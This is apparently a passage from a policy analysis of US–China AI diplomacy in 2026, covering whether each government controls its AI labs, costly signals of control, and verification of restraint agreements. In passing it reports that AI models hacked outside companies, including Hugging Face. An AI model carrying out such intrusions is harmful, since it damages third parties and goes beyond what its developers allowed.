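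The thesis covers only one country's reactions to one rival and does not examine how Chinese officials see American companies. Kot expects them to see civilian and military work in the United States as closely connected, since Chinese strategists have studied the American defence industry as a model. Recent events may have strengthened that impression. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, lists the blurring of civil and military boundaries among current trends in technology.

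The thesis provides evidence on only one side of the credibility–threat dilemma. It suggests that signs of Chinese control make Americans more afraid, but it does not examine whether they also make Americans more willing to believe a Chinese promise. It also counts the power to veto a company's decisions and the power to demand its help as the same kind of subordination.

### Reasons to plead weakness or exaggerate strength

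A government knows much more than foreigners do about its power over its companies, and it has reasons to misdescribe that power. Weakness can help in a negotiation. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that union leaders sometimes stir up their members before wage talks. If the members will strike over any offer below $2, the leaders can truthfully tell the employer that they cannot accept $1.60. An American president gains a similar advantage when Congress has fixed his position by law. Schelling also noted that a government too weak to collect taxes may receive foreign help that a stronger one would not.

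An American negotiator could refuse a Chinese demand to restrict open-weight models by saying the courts would strike the restriction down. The claim might be true, since the Supreme Court has been sceptical of new agency powers, but it would also be a convenient excuse to refuse.

Weak control can also give a government an excuse for breaking a promise. The political scientist Robert Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, when a government chooses to break an agreement, from involuntary defection, when people at home prevent it from keeping one. He warned that a government may pass off a voluntary defection as involuntary, and that outsiders may struggle to tell the difference. In 1969, for example, the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, privately promised President Nixon that Japan would limit textile exports. Japan's textile companies resisted, the two governments did not settle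 the matter until 1971, and Nixon felt betrayed.

A government that says it could not control its companies last time will find it harder to convince others of its next promise, so governments have a reason to exaggerate their control. Beijing has another reason, because Xi says that the Party leads every area of Chinese life, and admitting that a start-up had ignored it would be embarrassing at home. But Beijing also has reasons to play down its control when Chinese companies are looking for foreign customers, as a vice-minister did during the dispute over Huawei. A negotiator who then promised that every Chinese lab would obey Beijing would make those customers nervous again.

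Exaggerating its control is also dangerous for a government if a company breaks the rules. A government that has claimed complete control cannot easily blame the company, because its rival will conclude that the government cheated.

Negotiators have sometimes admitted that their power was limited and still had their promises believed. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels, while Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies. His negotiators worked to convince the others that domestic politics severely limited what he could promise, but that he could deliver what he did promise. Germany and Japan acted first, and Carter later kept his promise. Similarly, an American president could promise to keep dangerous closed AI models from certain users, which the government has shown it can do, while saying openly that he could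 not guarantee the same for open-weight models.

### Full control for threats, none for promises

Observers sometimes assume that a rival government controls its companies when they judge the threat it poses, but that it can't control them when they judge its promises. Kot quotes Antony Blinken, a former US secretary of state, as saying that in China "there's really no distinction between private companies and the state". If that were true, Beijing could keep any promise about its labs that it wanted to keep. Someone who agrees with Blinken can still distrust a Chinese promise because they doubt Beijing's intentions or find them hard to check, but not because DeepSeek or Alibaba might act independently.

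A rival can consistently expect both little compliance and a large threat from a government if it thinks that government has a lot of control and bad intentions, as in the last row of the table. It is also consistent to believe that a government can direct companies better than it can stop them. Chinese writers who describe American labs as both tools of the Pentagon and beyond Washington's control could defend the two claims this way, since an army needs help from only one lab, while a ban works only if every lab obeys.

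Caution is another defence for using two different estimates of a government's control. An observer who doesn't know how much control a government has might assume a lot when preparing for war and very little when deciding whether to rely on a promise. Each assumption is prudent for its own purpose, but together they can describe an impossible situation. Suppose the observer knows that the two powers are equal but not whether they stand at 0.3 or 0.9, with *r* at 0.6 and *v* at 0.1. The worst figures are then compliance of 0.25, which requires both powers to be at 0.3, and a threat of 0.36, which requires both to be at 0.9.

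When officials compare an agreement with having none, they may treat the rival government's promise as nearly worthless because it has little control over its labs, and the labs as very dangerous because it has a lot. If they do, they will reject some agreements that would be worth having in either case. They could avoid this mistake by working through the decision twice, first assuming that the government controls its labs and then assuming that it does not.

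## How these judgments affect trust in promises of restraint

On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of pausing AI development. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Bessent was doubting China's motives and did not suggest that Beijing lacked the control to stop its labs.

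Evidence that settles doubts about a government's control over its AI firms may not settle doubts about its motives, and vice versa. Proof that DeepSeek obeys Beijing would not reassure an American who thinks Beijing wants to race, and proof that Washington can shut down a model would not reassure a Chinese official who thinks safety talk is a way of holding China back. In 2026, most of the doubts people voiced on both sides were about motive.

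### What the two governments agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but a planned second round never took place. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026.

| Summit | What they agreed about AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To start a dialogue between governments | The agenda and arrangements |
| Washington, September | To hold the next dialogue by November; to set up a channel for serious incidents | Which incidents to report, and in what detail |
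| Shenzhen, November | That humans should take part in military decisions; that "minimum guardrails" would be good | What "minimum" means |

In May Bessent described a goal of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement five days later was more general, confirming only "constructive exchanges" and the plan for a dialogue. Fudan University points out that Bessent's goal directed attention to terrorists and criminals and away from limits on either state's actions.

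Each side also had an unflattering explanation for the other's interest in talking. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

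Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations the weekend before the September summit. The official Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Bessent focused on the incident channel, but according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House fact sheet after the summit did not make clear what would count as an incident. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, which China agreed to adopt in the talks.

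Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not discussed how to define "minimum guardrails". He also said he would not allow strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also reports that Washington had tightened chip restrictions three days earlier.

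### Whether anyone raised control of companies

Published accounts of the summits do not describe either president asking whether the other could control his country's labs. But the subject did come up around the September talks. Reuters reported that Washington had suggested asking labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. That proposal would have avoided the question of government control by relying on the companies.

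On August 30, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, set two conditions for talks. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) treats them as China's terms. The first, which concerns American motives, was that the two sides should distinguish real security threats from technological competition. The second was that Washington should prove its rules bind American companies. The account asked whether the United States should investigate companies such as Anthropic, and subject them to outside audits, before asking China to restrict its models.

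The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met the second condition. Washington forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, whose models had hacked the company Hugging Face. An Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier labs from 2028.

Washington kept its main framework for frontier models secret, so the framework gives foreign governments little reassurance. The Illinois law is public, but it is one state's law, and the audits are more than a year away.

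Washington was also playing down its power over the labs to other audiences. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in July Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against talk of a US technology "kill switch". That message suits foreign customers, who don't want Washington to be able to cut them off, but a Chinese negotiator would need assurance that it has that power before trusting a US promise to restrain the labs.

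Yao (2026), a scholar at Fudan University, expressed the clearest Chinese doubt about Washington's control over AI firms in a Shanghai newspaper in August. Yao argued that the White House framework treated open and closed models differently, partly because that was easier to administer. Yao also argued that a single American system of regulation was unlikely soon and that frontier regulation would depend on continual compromise among several parties. This doubt is reasonable, since Washington had publicly shown its power only over closed models.

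### Chinese reactions to Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic published three important proposals in 2026, and the first probably influenced how Chinese readers responded to the later two. The first was a paper, released on May 14 during the Beijing summit, that described two possible futures for 2028. In the one Anthropic preferred, America led China in AI by 12 to 24 months. To achieve that lead, the company proposed tighter chip controls, limits on Chinese labs' access to American models, and more promotion of American AI abroad.

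Chinese state media unsurprisingly disliked the paper, which was a plan for restraining China. In *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, Tang and Hu (2026) dismissed it as self-interested. A longer article in the same newspaper, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, offered some evidence: Anthropic charged far more than DeepSeek for similar work, and it had advertised for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000. High prices give Anthropic a reason to fear cheap competitors, but they don't show that it would have held different views if its models were cheaper.

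Three weeks later, Anthropic warned in a report called *When AI Builds Itself* that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. It suggested that leading labs slow down or pause, but only if labs in several countries did so together and could verify each other's compliance.

The most careful Chinese response is the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by Yao and four colleagues at Fudan. They had doubts about motive, control and verification.

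Their main evidence about motive was timing. Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing on June 1, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, published its pause proposal three days later, and released new models on June 9. They also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

None of this is strong evidence of insincerity. Amodei may have become more worried as the models improved, and releasing a model is consistent with thinking that a pause works only if everyone joins. But the proposal did not require Anthropic to give up anything unless its competitors agreed, so a sceptical reader could learn little from it about the company's motives.

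The Fudan researchers argued that a pause agreed among companies would fail without states to enforce it, and that state priorities increasingly set the pace of AI research. A lab might sincerely want to stop while its government wanted it to continue. They also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use one of its models and design offensive cyber operations. If Washington depends on a lab for such work, it has a reason to oppose a pause even if the lab wants one.

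### The September essay and the slowdowns

Amodei went further in a September essay that called for pacing the development of frontier AI. He wrote that this would eventually require cooperation with China, but he also proposed restrictions that he thought would slow China enough to widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

Chinese critics attacked this combination. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. The article, carried by People's Daily Online as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), reports that the essay mentions China 12 times. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security raises a company's valuation and makes it look like strategic infrastructure.

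The two parts of Amodei's proposal are consistent if he thinks America can safely slow down only when it is well ahead. But Beijing would then have to accept second place to join a slowdown, so Chinese officials could refuse even if they believed everything Amodei wrote about danger.

Some of Amodei's critics accepted that the danger was real. Liu said people should take the long-term risks seriously. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua seems to distrust Amodei's remedy more than his warning. She told the *Global Times* that he wanted to protect his company from cheap Chinese models, but in March she had written that China and the United States share a responsibility not to jointly contribute to "systemic, or even existential, risk".

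Engineers may have been angrier than the scholars. The day after Amodei's essay, a DeepSeek engineer wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic with the most advanced AI. Zhang thinks Chinese technologists, who have the closest contact with American AI researchers, are starting to see those researchers as driven only by hostility to China. Because this belief is about motive, showing that Washington has power over Anthropic would do little to change it.

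Anthropic and OpenAI paused training on new models in the summer after their models hacked outside companies, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. In the autumn, both announced further slowdowns and training delays. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

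Chinese reactions to these delays are much harder to find than reactions to the essay. They would be more informative, because a delay requires a company to give something up and an essay does not. Because the companies themselves decided to delay, a Chinese official impressed by the delays would have a reason to trust Anthropic or OpenAI a little more, but hardly any reason to trust a promise Washington made on behalf of Meta or xAI.

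### American responses to Chinese safety diplomacy

American analysts often treat Chinese statements about AI safety the way Chinese analysts treat Anthropic's. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Beijing uses AI governance to gain influence and help its companies sell abroad. In their view, if other countries copy Chinese rules, Chinese models will already comply and American developers will have to adapt. They also think Beijing sees model safety mainly as a way to protect the regime.

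Their evidence for the commercial benefits is good, but it is less useful for judging whether Chinese officials also worry about losing control of AI, since a government can fear a technology and still want to write the rules for it.

Some of the same evidence could make a Chinese promise more believable. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a Chinese standard that tells developers to check 4,000 items from each source of training data, and to reject the source if more than 5% are "illegal and negative". They cite it as a danger to free expression. A government that can impose rules this detailed on its labs might also be able to limit dangerous training, although checking a sample of text is easier than finding a hidden training run.

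In July Xi launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. In his speech he called for AI to remain under human control. Hajdari reports that observers described the organisation as a rival to Western-led efforts, and that Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow down. China had little obvious reason to slow down, since its best model was by then only 2.7% behind America's on one widely used ranking.

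The Center for American Progress was more hopeful about the same speech. It argues that an out-of-control AI system could threaten the Communist Party's rule, so Beijing has selfish reasons to cooperate. It also suspects that Chinese leaders feel confident about their own labs and worry more about an American lab rushing out a dangerous model. If that is right, Beijing's interest in American control over companies is much more than rhetorical. But this is an American think tank's guess, and it cites no Chinese source.

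MIRI, which campaigns on AI risk, finds it encouraging that the Chinese scientist Yi Zeng signed a call to pause large AI experiments. His signature is good evidence of his own concern but only weak evidence that his government shares it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose a step less demanding than a pause. They want a technical exchange with no negotiated commitments, in which neither side would have to decide whether the other could control its companies.

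American and European observers seldom credit Chinese labs with voluntary restraint. Chinese models have to pass official reviews before release, so when a lab holds something back, outsiders may assume it was obeying a rule. Industry observers told Hajdari that many Chinese labs lacked the computing power for extensive safety training and had focused on capability instead. When Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model in July, the White House accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and Bessent suggested sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property, according to The Next Web.

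### Whether Beijing would keep a deal

Americans who think Chinese labs obey the party-state have reason to believe that Beijing could enforce an agreement. Wang comes close to saying this, and expects Beijing to negotiate from a more unified position than Washington can, but she does not conclude that Beijing would keep its word. She also warns that Chinese officials use "AI safety" to include ideological control, so the two governments could agree to the same wording but understand it differently.

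The opposite fear is that Beijing would cheat through companies that are private in name. It could promise that no lab would train a certain kind of model, secretly tell one lab to train one, and blame the company if anyone found out. It is hard to find an American author who makes this full argument about an AI agreement, but it follows easily from what officials say about Chinese companies. The Soviet Union did something similar when it hid biological weapons work in a civilian-looking organisation.

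An American who saw every lab as an arm of the state would not believe that excuse, but the risk of cheating is still a good reason to insist on ways of detecting secret training. The Fudan researchers have the same worry about American companies, which could announce a slowdown but continue the work internally.

Both arguments assume that Beijing controls its labs. They differ over what it wants, and more evidence of control cannot settle that.

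### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that beliefs about control changed anyone's trust is weak. If displays of control made promises more believable, there should have been signs of it in 2026. Beijing reversed the sale of Manus in April, but five months later Bessent still said the Chinese would not pause. Washington forced Anthropic's models offline in June, and the Fudan researchers responded by joking that perhaps Trump and his commerce secretary had read Anthropic's pause proposal closely. At the end of August, Chinese state media were still demanding proof that American rules applied to American companies.

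This comparison has obvious problems. Ministers and state media use public statements to bargain, so they might hide any increase in trust. Disputes over chips and distillation worsened during the same months and could have offset a small increase. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic may also have reduced trust. Duffy argues in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the quarrel made safety terms in American military contracts look reliable only as long as the government is willing to respect them.

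Most of the other evidence is commentary, and the exceptions don't measure how these judgments affect trust. Kimmel asked 13 former officials and dialogue participants which topics were promising, not whether either government could control its labs. Kot's study of export controls is more about fear than trust, and Zhang's conversation in Seoul was with only one man.

Unofficial dialogues could produce better evidence. In March 2026 researchers from the American Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan to compare how each country regulates frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Organisers of such meetings could ask participants before and after how likely they think each government is to keep a particular promise, and why. A survey could go further by describing the same promise to two groups of officials and telling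 only one group that the government making it had recently stopped a lab. If both groups thought the promise about equally likely to be kept, control would probably matter less to trust than much of the theory suggests.

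## What actions could show that a government controls its AI companies

Any government can claim to control its AI companies. A rival learns more from a costly signal, an action that a government without the claimed intention or ability would be unwilling or unable to take. Most research on costly signals is about intentions, so it needs some adjustment before it can be used to judge control.

### How costly signals work

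In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands, for example with a public threat or promise that would lose them support at home if they backed down. Or they can sink costs, by spending money they cannot recover on something such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

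*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that the two methods differ in when a government incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the government does later. Combining these differences gives four kinds of signal.

| | Cost is the same whatever the government does later | Cost depends on what the government does later |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays now | Sunk costs, such as the price of building a base abroad | Reducible costs, such as bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly |
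| Government pays later | Instalment costs, such as the price of running the base | Tied hands, such as public anger if leaders back down |

Quek tested all four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read about a country that threatened war over territory and sent a signal that cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then judged whether it would carry out the threat. Every kind of signal made the threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs helped when the cost was low. Participants judged threats by unnamed countries, so the result may not carry over to promises by Washington or Beijing. Reassuring a rival may also be harder, because the signals that do so are usually costly even for a government that means well.

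CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI. A government can tie its hands by publicly committing to test models. Licensing rules and testing facilities count as sunk costs, and long-term checks on chips in data centres as instalment costs. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner warn that companies may see these costs differently from governments, and may have interests that conflict with those of their home country.

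### Patell and Guest's model of restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten the rival's survival. In their model a state is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. The state sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the state gets its lead and chooses whether to exploit it.

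Suppose that exploiting the lead is worth 50 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would leave each side 10 worse off. The state ties its hands by promising not to exploit the lead and accepting a penalty if it does. If the penalty is 40, an aggressive state still gains 10 by breaking the promise, so it will. If the penalty is 60, it would lose 10, so it keeps its word. The penalty must therefore be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. Both kinds of state would accept such a penalty to avoid a war, so accepting it doesn't reveal the state's intentions, but the rival can rely on the promise whatever those intentions are.

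Sunk costs cannot show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state would pay any sum that a restrained one would. A restrained state would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain 50 later.

Patell and Guest doubt that political embarrassment alone is a large enough penalty. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it, and a state with overwhelming power might not care what other states thought.

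Leaders can also change their minds or lose office. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, V_B the rival's loss if the state then exploits its lead, and *c* the rival's cost of a preventive war. On average, waiting costs the rival *p* × V_B, so it holds back only if

*p* × V_B ≤ *c*, or *p* ≤ *c*/V_B

With *c* = 10 and V_B = 100, the limit is 10%. If the chance of a change of heart is 5%, the average loss from waiting is 5, which is less than the loss from war. If the chance is 20%, the average loss is 20 and reassurance fails. A 3% chance each year adds up to about 11.5% over a four-year presidential term, which is above the limit.

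This limit seems to matter only when the penalty is too small to deter an aggressive state. If the penalty is large enough, a state that turns aggressive still has reason to keep its promise, unless its new leaders value the gain from breaking it more than the old ones did.

### Showing ability instead of intention

Patell and Guest treat the state as a single actor whose intentions are in doubt. That suits their question of what the American government would do with powerful AI. But a government's promise about private companies can also fail because the companies disobey. A penalty gives a president a reason to stop them but not the power to do so.

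A government's willingness to accept a penalty for violations by its AI companies can show whether it controls them, because a government with weak control expects to pay more often. Suppose an agreement is worth 20 to a government, minus a penalty of 50 if one of its companies breaks it. A government that sees a 10% chance of a violation expects to lose 5 and signs, while one that sees a 60% chance expects to lose 30 and refuses. Signing is evidence of control only if violations come to light, since a government that expects to hide them would sign anyway.

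A government's ability to stop its AI labs is in one way harder to fake than its intention to show restraint. An aggressive state can imitate a restrained one by spending the same amount of money, but a government that lacks power over its labs cannot easily halt one that wants to continue. It can, however, stage a halt with a willing lab. The lab might want a favour, need time to repair its model anyway, or agree with the government, as Altman did about code-breaking research.

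A halt at an AI lab is stronger evidence of government control if a government without that control would find it hard to stage. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a government can stop its labs, and that a government able to do so would manage a particular halt 80% of the time. If a government unable to stop its labs could stage the halt 20% of the time, seeing it should raise the rival's estimate to 80%. If such a government could stage it 60% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 57%. A halt is more convincing when the lab protests, sues or visibly loses money.

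Even a genuine halt is evidence only of present control. A court could later strike down the law behind it. Patell and Guest point out that sums that seem large today may look trivial once AI has made a country much richer. Similarly, the fines a government threatens to impose on a lab could become trivial as the lab grows.

### Five possible signals

| Signal | Main cost to the government | What a rival could see | How to fake it |
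|---|---|---|---|
| Binding licences | Slower releases, lawsuits | The law and any published refusals | Approve everything |
| Penalty against a favoured firm | Harm to a national champion | Fines and lost business | Compensate the firm quietly |
| Halt at short notice | Lost sales or research time | A closed product, but rarely a stopped training run | Arrange it with a willing lab |
| Compute reporting (companies declare large uses of computing power) | Small | The rule, but usually not the reports | Accept incomplete reports |
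| Foreign inspection | Exposure of commercial and military secrets | Whatever inspectors may visit | Prepare some sites and hide others |

China's registration system for chatbots is already a binding licence. According to an analysis in Lawfare, it reaches further than China's long-standing reviews of films and books, which cover only finished works. Beijing publishes its approvals, but foreigners learn little from them and would learn more from refusals. Washington's reported rejections of several models would also be useful evidence, but they were secret.

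Fines on favoured firms are easy to see. In 2021, China fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for abusing its market position. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking its privacy promises. Both companies paid and kept growing. A fine is evidence that a government will punish an important company after it breaks the rules, but to keep a promise about AI training, the government would have to stop the company beforehand.

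Shutting down a product or feature is better evidence, especially if several competitors do it at once. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba disabled the popular custom AI characters in their apps before new rules on humanlike AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, and that Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, which led users to protest about lost conversations. Three rivals are unlikely to annoy their own customers just for show. But the companies had known about the rules since April, ByteDance called its decision a product adjustment, and the lost revenue may have been small.

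An order that takes effect within a day gives companies less time to prepare or bargain, as when Anthropic withdrew two models in June. Anyone could check both of these halts by trying to use the products. For training, governments might need a drill in which each side names a lab in the other country, and that country's government has to halt a training run there for a few days. A weak government that could count on only three of its five labs to cooperate could expect to pass 60% of the time if its rival picked one lab at random, but only 10% of the time if its rival picked three. Labs would resent the lost time, and observers would need some way to confirm that the training had stopped.

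Compute reporting would help a government show that it controls its AI companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that companies declare large training runs in advance and that auditors receive anonymised reports from the biggest data centres. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Auditors would learn nothing about the content of the work from this check.

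Reporting gives a government information about AI companies, and Belfield would also give it leverage over them by letting only companies that accept oversight buy large numbers of advanced chips. The plan depends on the most capable models continuing to need enormous data centres. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less useful if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed that need.

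### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The banned technologies include large models trained on the state's most sensitive data and advanced AI agents built for defence or core government work.

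Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains which other models the draft would restrict. It would cover a model if its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it, if it has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, so of these three, it would mainly affect ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. DeepSeek's V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but is exempt because its weights are published.

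Beijing's AI export controls concern transfers of the technology itself, such as installing a restricted model on computers abroad. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The draft is good evidence that Beijing wants to be able to stop such transfers. Rong traces it partly to the sale of Manus, which officials had to undo after it closed. Some of the new system is already binding. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared, a month before public consultation ended. Since September 15, officials have also been able to restrict the travel of citizens who break export-control rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export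 control regime*.

The draft is much weaker evidence that Beijing could keep a promise of restraint, because it sets no limit on what labs train or sell inside China. Beijing would also give up little under the draft, since keeping valuable technology away from foreign competitors is in its interest.

American observers can interpret China's proposed export controls on AI technology in other ways. China's commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software on its own, which also worries Washington. But the trade specialist Wendy Cutler saw them as a sign that the US-China trade truce was fragile and warned that Washington might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026).

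The reaction to earlier reports of the plan is also discouraging, because at least one American analyst treated Beijing's possible restrictions on its own labs as a reason for more pressure on China. In July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed controls on advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, took this as a sign that Beijing was worried about its own models' hacking abilities, and argued that this made it more important to cut China's access to advanced chips.

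The treatment of open-weight models will be the main test of government control. If published technology is exempt, a lab could escape the controls by publishing its weights. The ministry also promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, so officials may intend to approve new models before labs publish them. Refusing to let Moonshot or Alibaba publish a model because of its hacking abilities would be a far better signal of control than the draft. China would lose users and influence abroad, and foreigners could see that the weights had not appeared. They would still need evidence that the lab had wanted to publish.

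### Showing the power to stop without the power to direct

Three of these signals show little about whether a government can direct its AI companies' work: a licence that depends only on published safety tests, a requirement to report compute to a civilian agency, and an order to stop a project when the lab remains free to choose its next one.

Penalising favoured firms is the riskiest way for a government to show control, because foreigners have to guess what it was punishing. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped Ant's share sale days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech, so observers could reasonably conclude that officials were punishing disloyalty. A penalty would be easier to accept as regulation if the firm had broken a published rule and the government released the evidence.

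A government's order to halt a model is most reassuring when its own military loses something as a result. If Washington blocked a model that the Pentagon wanted, or Beijing one that the PLA wanted, the order would be hard to explain as preparation for war. A government could also let a company turn down military work without punishing it. Washington did the opposite when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. In China, censorship would make it hard for foreigners to tell whether such a refusal was real.

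### What verification would add

Verification, which means checking directly whether the other side is keeping a promise, could replace some of the trust that its government controls its AI companies. If inspectors could confirm that no Chinese lab was training a forbidden model, American officials would not need to know whether the labs had obeyed an order or held back by choice.

Two studies from 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker and colleagues and *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues, examine how verification might work. Drawing on both, Patell and Guest argue that inspectors would have to establish that the models they know about are not dangerous and that there are no dangerous models they don't know about.

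Testing known models is difficult because the methods are new and labs want to protect their secrets. Anyone with a model's weights can also undo its safety training cheaply, so inspectors would have to check that nobody had changed the model after the test. The tamper-evident records that Dong proposed in 2026 could help, and so could the specific, checkable claims that Shih, Song and colleagues want in place of general safety goals.

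Ruling out secret models is harder, and might require tracking most of the advanced chips in a country. CNAS (2026) suggests requiring exported chips to report their location, and notes that Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that could start to make this possible. In 2024, researchers found that Huawei had probably used another company as a front to obtain nearly three million chips made by TSMC of Taiwan, which shows why tracking is needed. But a chip's location does not reveal who is using it, since labs can rent computers abroad.

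Most of these methods need help from the government whose companies are being inspected. Satellites can find a large data centre, but foreign inspectors need permission to enter it and records from the company that runs it. The host government has to make reluctant companies cooperate, and it must not warn them about visits. Nvidia might build location checks into chips it sells to China, but Huawei would have little reason to do the same unless Beijing insisted.

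Allowing foreign inspections is in itself a fairly good signal that a government controls its AI companies. A government that opens a private lab to foreigners over the lab's objections has shown power over the company and made a real sacrifice to do so. In the 1990s American drug companies resisted inspections meant to detect biological weapons, and AI labs have secrets that may be worth even more. An American president might need a new law to overcome the labs' resistance.

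Inspectors can find a forbidden training run but cannot stop it, so the host government still needs the power to do so. An agreement can also punish the host government for any violation, whoever ordered it. Patell and Guest describe a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A complaint from one participant could start a countdown, after which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but China and Russia refused to recognise the result, so even an automatic penalty depends on other governments to apply it.

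Patell and Guest also suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control, as a kind of deposit. It would use the chips remotely and lose them if it broke its promise. Private companies own most American AI chips, so Washington would first have to persuade or force them to send the chips abroad.
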